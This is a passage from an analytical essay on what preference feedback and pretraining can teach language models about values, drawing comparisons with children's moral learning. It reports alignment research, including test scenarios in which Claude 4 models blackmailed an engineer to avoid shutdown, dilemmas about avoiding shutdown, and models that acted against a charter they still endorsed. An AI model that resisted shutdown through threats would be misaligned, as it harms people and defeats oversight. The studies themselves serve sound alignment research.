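Any learner, child or not, could use the size principle to infer that the narrow version of a rule is more likely than the broad one, provided it can represent both and has some idea of how its teacher picks examples. May suggests that research on these mechanisms could help engineers build moral competence into AI, and adds that if AI systems given the same evidence as children didn't learn the same rules, that might count against Nichols's theory. The comparison would be fair only if the systems also started with the concepts that Nichols assumes the learner already has.

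Grusec and Goodnow's first condition also carries over, since any learner can misread what a correction is about. The second is harder to transfer because it assumes a learner with wishes of its own, including a wish to be on good terms with the teacher. Induction also relies on the learner's existing wishes. "You made her cry" gives a child a reason to stop only if the child already minds when others cry. Toddlers often do, so the parent's explanation can connect a new rule to an existing concern. A learner without that concern would learn only what caused the crying.

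The overjustification effect likewise requires an existing motive for the reward to displace. If a learner had no interest in helping before anyone rewarded it for helping, the drawing experiment gives no reason to expect rewards to reduce that interest.

Nichols has given two accounts of how knowing a rule relates to caring about it. As Levy explains, the earlier account, in *Sentimental Rules*, held that moral judgement depends on feelings as well as rules. The later one, in *Rational Rules*, holds that having a rule in mind can itself motivate people to follow it. Three-year-olds provide some evidence for the later view, since they protest when a puppet breaks the rules of a game they have just learned, even though nobody gets hurt. But this may be specific to human children, who seem disposed to treat other people's rules as binding. A learner without that disposition could correctly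 predict which acts people would condemn, even in new cases, and still have no motive to avoid them.

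## What preference feedback settles about a model's values

Suppose a user asks a language model to help write a job reference for a friend who was once caught stealing. The model has already learned from its training text that people value both loyalty and honesty, but this doesn't settle which values it should act on, including whether it should be loyal to the user's friend. Even if the developers want it to weigh both, it still has to decide what to do when they conflict, and the raters may never have compared two references for someone who had stolen. Preference feedback might teach a model what people value, which values to act on, or how to resolve conflicts between them, but it is much better suited to the first than to the other two.

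### Two reward functions that fit the same choices

Suppose that when a user asks about a named person, raters care whether the reply helps the user and whether it protects that person's privacy. The first reward function below gives one point for help and three for privacy, and the second gives three for help and one for privacy.

| Reply | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Helps and protects privacy | 4 | 4 |
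| Protects privacy but doesn't help | 3 | 1 |
| Helps but reveals private facts | 1 | 3 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 |

Four replies make six pairs, and the two functions rank five of those pairs the same way. They disagree only on the sixth, where the choice is whether to reveal private facts in order to help. If raters never compare the two replies in that pair, a reward model could learn either function and still predict every choice correctly.

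If raters always pick the reply they value more, further ratings of the same five pairs won't help. Less consistent raters would reveal more, because how often they pick the reply they value less shows how strong their preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters with the first set of values would prefer the first reply to the second 73% of the time, while raters with the second set would do so 95% of the time. This works only if the raters' inconsistency follows the formula, and it can't reveal the effect of anything that never varied in the rated replies, such as whether the named person is a child.

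### What behaviour leaves open

Inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if the person acts perfectly. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then equally good. Since the behaviour alone couldn't identify the right function, Ng and Russell added a sensible rule of their own and chose the function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

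Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains ambiguous about a reward function given infinite data of several kinds. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. For most kinds of data, any reward function that fits the data will produce the right behaviour as long as the learner stays in the environment where it learned.

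Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can disagree when the environment changes. Suppose a doctor's decisions show that prescribing a drug is worth 5 points on average, and the drug cures half of the patients who take it. A reward function that gives 10 points for a cure and nothing otherwise fits everything the doctor does, but so does one that gives 10 points for a failure and nothing for a cure. In a hospital where the drug cures 90% of patients, the first function values the prescription at 9 points and the second at 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the odds of different outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can assign any value to an action.

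This result applies to demonstrations, and only when rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Comparisons between complete episodes would rule out the absurd function, because raters would see the patient recover. But raters often judge a model's medical advice without finding out what happened to anyone who followed it, so their feedback is closer to demonstrations in this respect.

These proofs assume that people choose in the way the learning algorithm expects. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes may want them, or may want to quit and lack the willpower. To explain the purchases, an observer needs both a reward function and a "planner", which turns the person's wants into actions, biases included. Any reward function provably fits any behaviour when paired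 with the right planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. An observer who could predict every purchase would still not know whether the smoker loves cigarettes or hates them and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations makes this problem worse, even though it helps with grammar. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Any full explanation must be enough to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The explanation "this person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do" is hardly any longer than that description. A realistic explanation, which lists the person's biases, is probably longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the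 person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, adds almost nothing to the length.

The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. Still, it gives us strong reason to think that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

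Raters who tend to choose longer answers may value detail, or length may be fooling them. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters' mistakes are random and most common when two replies are nearly equal, so a reward model that uses it will treat a consistent bias towards length as something people value.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Training a single reward model on many people's choices raises a further problem, even if each person chooses perfectly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The few who need a grant would benefit greatly from reading about them.

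Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises the average by 3.2 points, but users prefer the reply without it 80% of the time, so the reward model learns to leave it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.4 points, yet everyone would make the same choices. No method could distinguish the two cases from the choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons, however many it gets.

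They also proved that a reward model instead ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average chance that a rater prefers a reply to the alternatives. This gives the same ranking as average benefit if raters' differences from the average follow the same pattern for every reply. It goes wrong when a few people care intensely about something that barely affects the rest. Giving intense preferences more weight is also risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences may be fanatics.

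Raters can also disagree because they are following different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together, then tested them on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
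|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which instruction lay behind each choice. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, with a wide range where raters' standards conflict. Ranking replies by the bottom of the range instead of the average cut the share of harmful replies that scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness. But the researchers themselves decided that disagreement should count against a reply, and they could not have learned this from the raters' choices.

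### Optimising an imperfect estimate

A reward model's mistakes may hardly matter when it compares ordinary replies. They matter more once training searches for the highest-scoring replies, because some of those score highly only by mistake. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against them. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell.

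Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of feedback to this picture. Their formula for the improvement in the gold score is roughly

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The reasoning starts from a simple picture in which the quality of replies follows a bell curve. The best of n random replies is then, on average, at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations better than a typical one. M comparisons can involve no more than 2M different replies, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't bring any improvement that the feedback supports, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

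Gains therefore grow very slowly with feedback. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of replies, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

The theory treats the quality of each reply as independent of every other, so judging one reply teaches the learner nothing about similar ones. Real reward models do generalise, which makes the formula's close fit a little surprising. The experiments also define the gold model's score as the truth, so the measured gap comes from too few labels and too small a reward model. If human raters are consistently wrong, more of their choices would only teach the reward model the mistake more accurately.

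### Could pretraining supply the missing assumptions?

The evidence children get about grammar also fits many rules, and they succeed because they don't treat all the rules as equally likely. A language model has expectations too, formed from training text that includes privacy laws, advice columns, court judgments and novels about betrayal. In the privacy example, those expectations could make the first reward function far more plausible than the second, and then nobody would need to rate the sixth pair.

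At the optimum under a KL penalty, two replies with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. That model's training text is full of the shared assumptions about human irrationality that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A model trained on thousands of accounts of people trying to quit smoking won't conclude that smokers seek out cigarettes because they hate them.

Pretraining text is good evidence of what people value but weaker evidence of what the model will do, because it also describes blackmailers and murderous computers, and a base model can continue their stories as fluently as anyone else's. Several teams have tried changing the text to give feedback training a better starting point.

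In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used feedback during pretraining. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on text in which an automatic scorer had tagged each sentence as good or bad, then prompted the models with the "good" tag. The resulting text had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without tags. Models that got the tags only in the last half or the last tenth of training produced more offensive text than those that had them from the start. The team suggested that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, although they didn't compare their method with RLHF.

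In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI. For some models they removed most mentions of AI, and for others they added invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. They then gave the models dilemmas with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown.

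| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, dilemmas covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence, because the team had written nearly 3,000 documents about situations similar to each dilemma in the first set. Random answers would score 50%, so the unmodified model may have had no clear idea what an AI should do, rather than a settled preference for misbehaving. The documents about good behaviour still had a large effect, including on new dilemmas.

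Much of the effect survived further training. After 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford to restart pretraining, but it is hard to reconcile with Korbak's result. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, instead introduces the desired character from the first token.

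Tice and colleagues also found that, after the later training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the unmodified one. Perhaps a model has to recognise bad behaviour before feedback can discourage it. The researchers didn't test whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning, and their documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

### Teaching reasons

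Anthropic found the same problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the feedback. Nearly all the safety training had used ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model tools and had it act on its own. They think the model reverted to how its pretraining text suggested an AI would act in a dramatic story. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

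The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. In another set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

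The benefit from examples with reasons resembles the finding that parents' explanations are associated with better moral development than their threats are. An example of an AI not sending a threatening email could teach many lessons, including "avoid email" and "do nothing", and an explanation narrows them down. But the examples with reasons were also better written, and the misalignment rate was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude revised the advice to fit the company's principles. It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit came from the reasons themselves.

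Those principles appear in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. Anthropic explains its reasons throughout the document because it thinks this is more likely to cultivate good values. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AI, none of them aimed at the blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

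The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They had apparently learned the constitution as a description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves.

### When the documents and the feedback disagree

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test that closely matches the problem of two reward functions. They trained models to choose ships for trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship, and tested them on cases where the two favoured different ships.

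When the examples were ambiguous, the model's choices depended on the documents it had read, as the defence of pretraining predicts. A model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and a model that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. But when the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

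A sensible learner might do the same, because the ambiguous examples contained no information about which motive the teacher wanted and all 164 informative ones favored profit. The documents may still have taught the model something, but the reversal shows that they give little protection against errors in feedback. A few mistaken ratings could be the only ones that bear on a conflict. The reversal is also hard to detect, since asking the model about its values would reveal no change.

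The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In a different model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the ambiguous training used demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship.

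Documents also gave only limited help with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the training examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, reading the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. Baines and colleagues tested public methods and note that AI companies may use better ones.

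### Reverting to pretrained behaviour

If a model's values come mostly from pretraining, later feedback may not have a lasting effect. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models behave like springs, which return to their original shape once the force on them changes. Their theory treats training as data compression and predicts that a small amount of new training will damage what a model learned from a small dataset far more than what it learned from a large one. Since there is far more pretraining text than feedback, the model should lose what it learned from feedback first.

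In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one produced a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny. This may mean that it is easier to return a model to its earlier behavior than to move it toward its later behavior, or only that the earlier copies wrote more predictable replies.

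In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first round started better but deteriorated faster in the second and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as a return to pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Because the second round taught the opposite behaviour, the experiment can't show that a model would drift back on its own.

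If models tend to return to the values they learned in pretraining, then putting good values there would help them last. But the charter experiment doesn't fit this theory well, because 164 examples overrode training on 190 million tokens of documents. One possible explanation is that the model kept the description of the charter it had learned from the documents, and the examples changed only whether it acted on that description. If so, the size of a dataset protects a model's knowledge of values better than its habit of following them.

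### Where the comparison with grammar fails

A community's usage determines what is grammatical. If everyone in a town began to say "mouses", the word would become correct there, so the whole town could not be mistaken. A child who ends up speaking as the community does has therefore learned the grammar correctly, and researchers can mark a grammar test by asking native speakers.

Approval doesn't seem to make an act right in the same way. Many societies have approved of slavery. People who opposed it knew what their neighbours thought and said their neighbours were wrong, and hardly anyone now doubts that the opponents were right. A model trained on such a society's preferences would have learned to defend slavery, and more feedback would have made it do so more consistently.

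A moral relativist could answer that slavery was right by that society's standards and is wrong by ours, and that the question has no further answer. The comparison with grammar holds on that view, but the view also implies that the first people to oppose an approved practice are always mistaken. Relativists can avoid this by saying that a society's deeper principles may condemn what most of its members accept. But then, even for a relativist, approval of particular acts doesn't settle what is right, and ratings are only evidence about the principles.

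Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further assumption. This holds for any amount of pretraining text. A model can learn from the text which assumptions people make, but using them to decide what to do is a further step.

The comparison works better for conventions such as queueing or forms of address, where common practice settles what to do. Communities also disagree about language, but a linguist can describe two dialects without choosing between them. The college chatbot has to choose, because it can only mention the grant or leave it out.

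The text a model is trained on also contains arguments, which can lead people to reject what their neighbours approve of. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the document method to a subject on which common practice and moral argument often diverge. A model that learned to reason well about such subjects might reach conclusions that its raters reject. Their ratings can't show whether the model reasoned badly or noticed something they missed. This problem doesn't arise when a child learns grammar, because a child whose grammar differs from everyone else's has simply made an error.

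Developers might still have good reasons to make a model follow people's approval. A judge applies laws that may be unwise, partly because it matters who gets to decide. Similarly, one could argue that people should set the rules for AI systems even though they will sometimes get them wrong. That would answer the question of which values a model should act on, but the ratings can't provide that answer, because developers have to choose the raters and a way of combining their votes before there is a reward model to train on.
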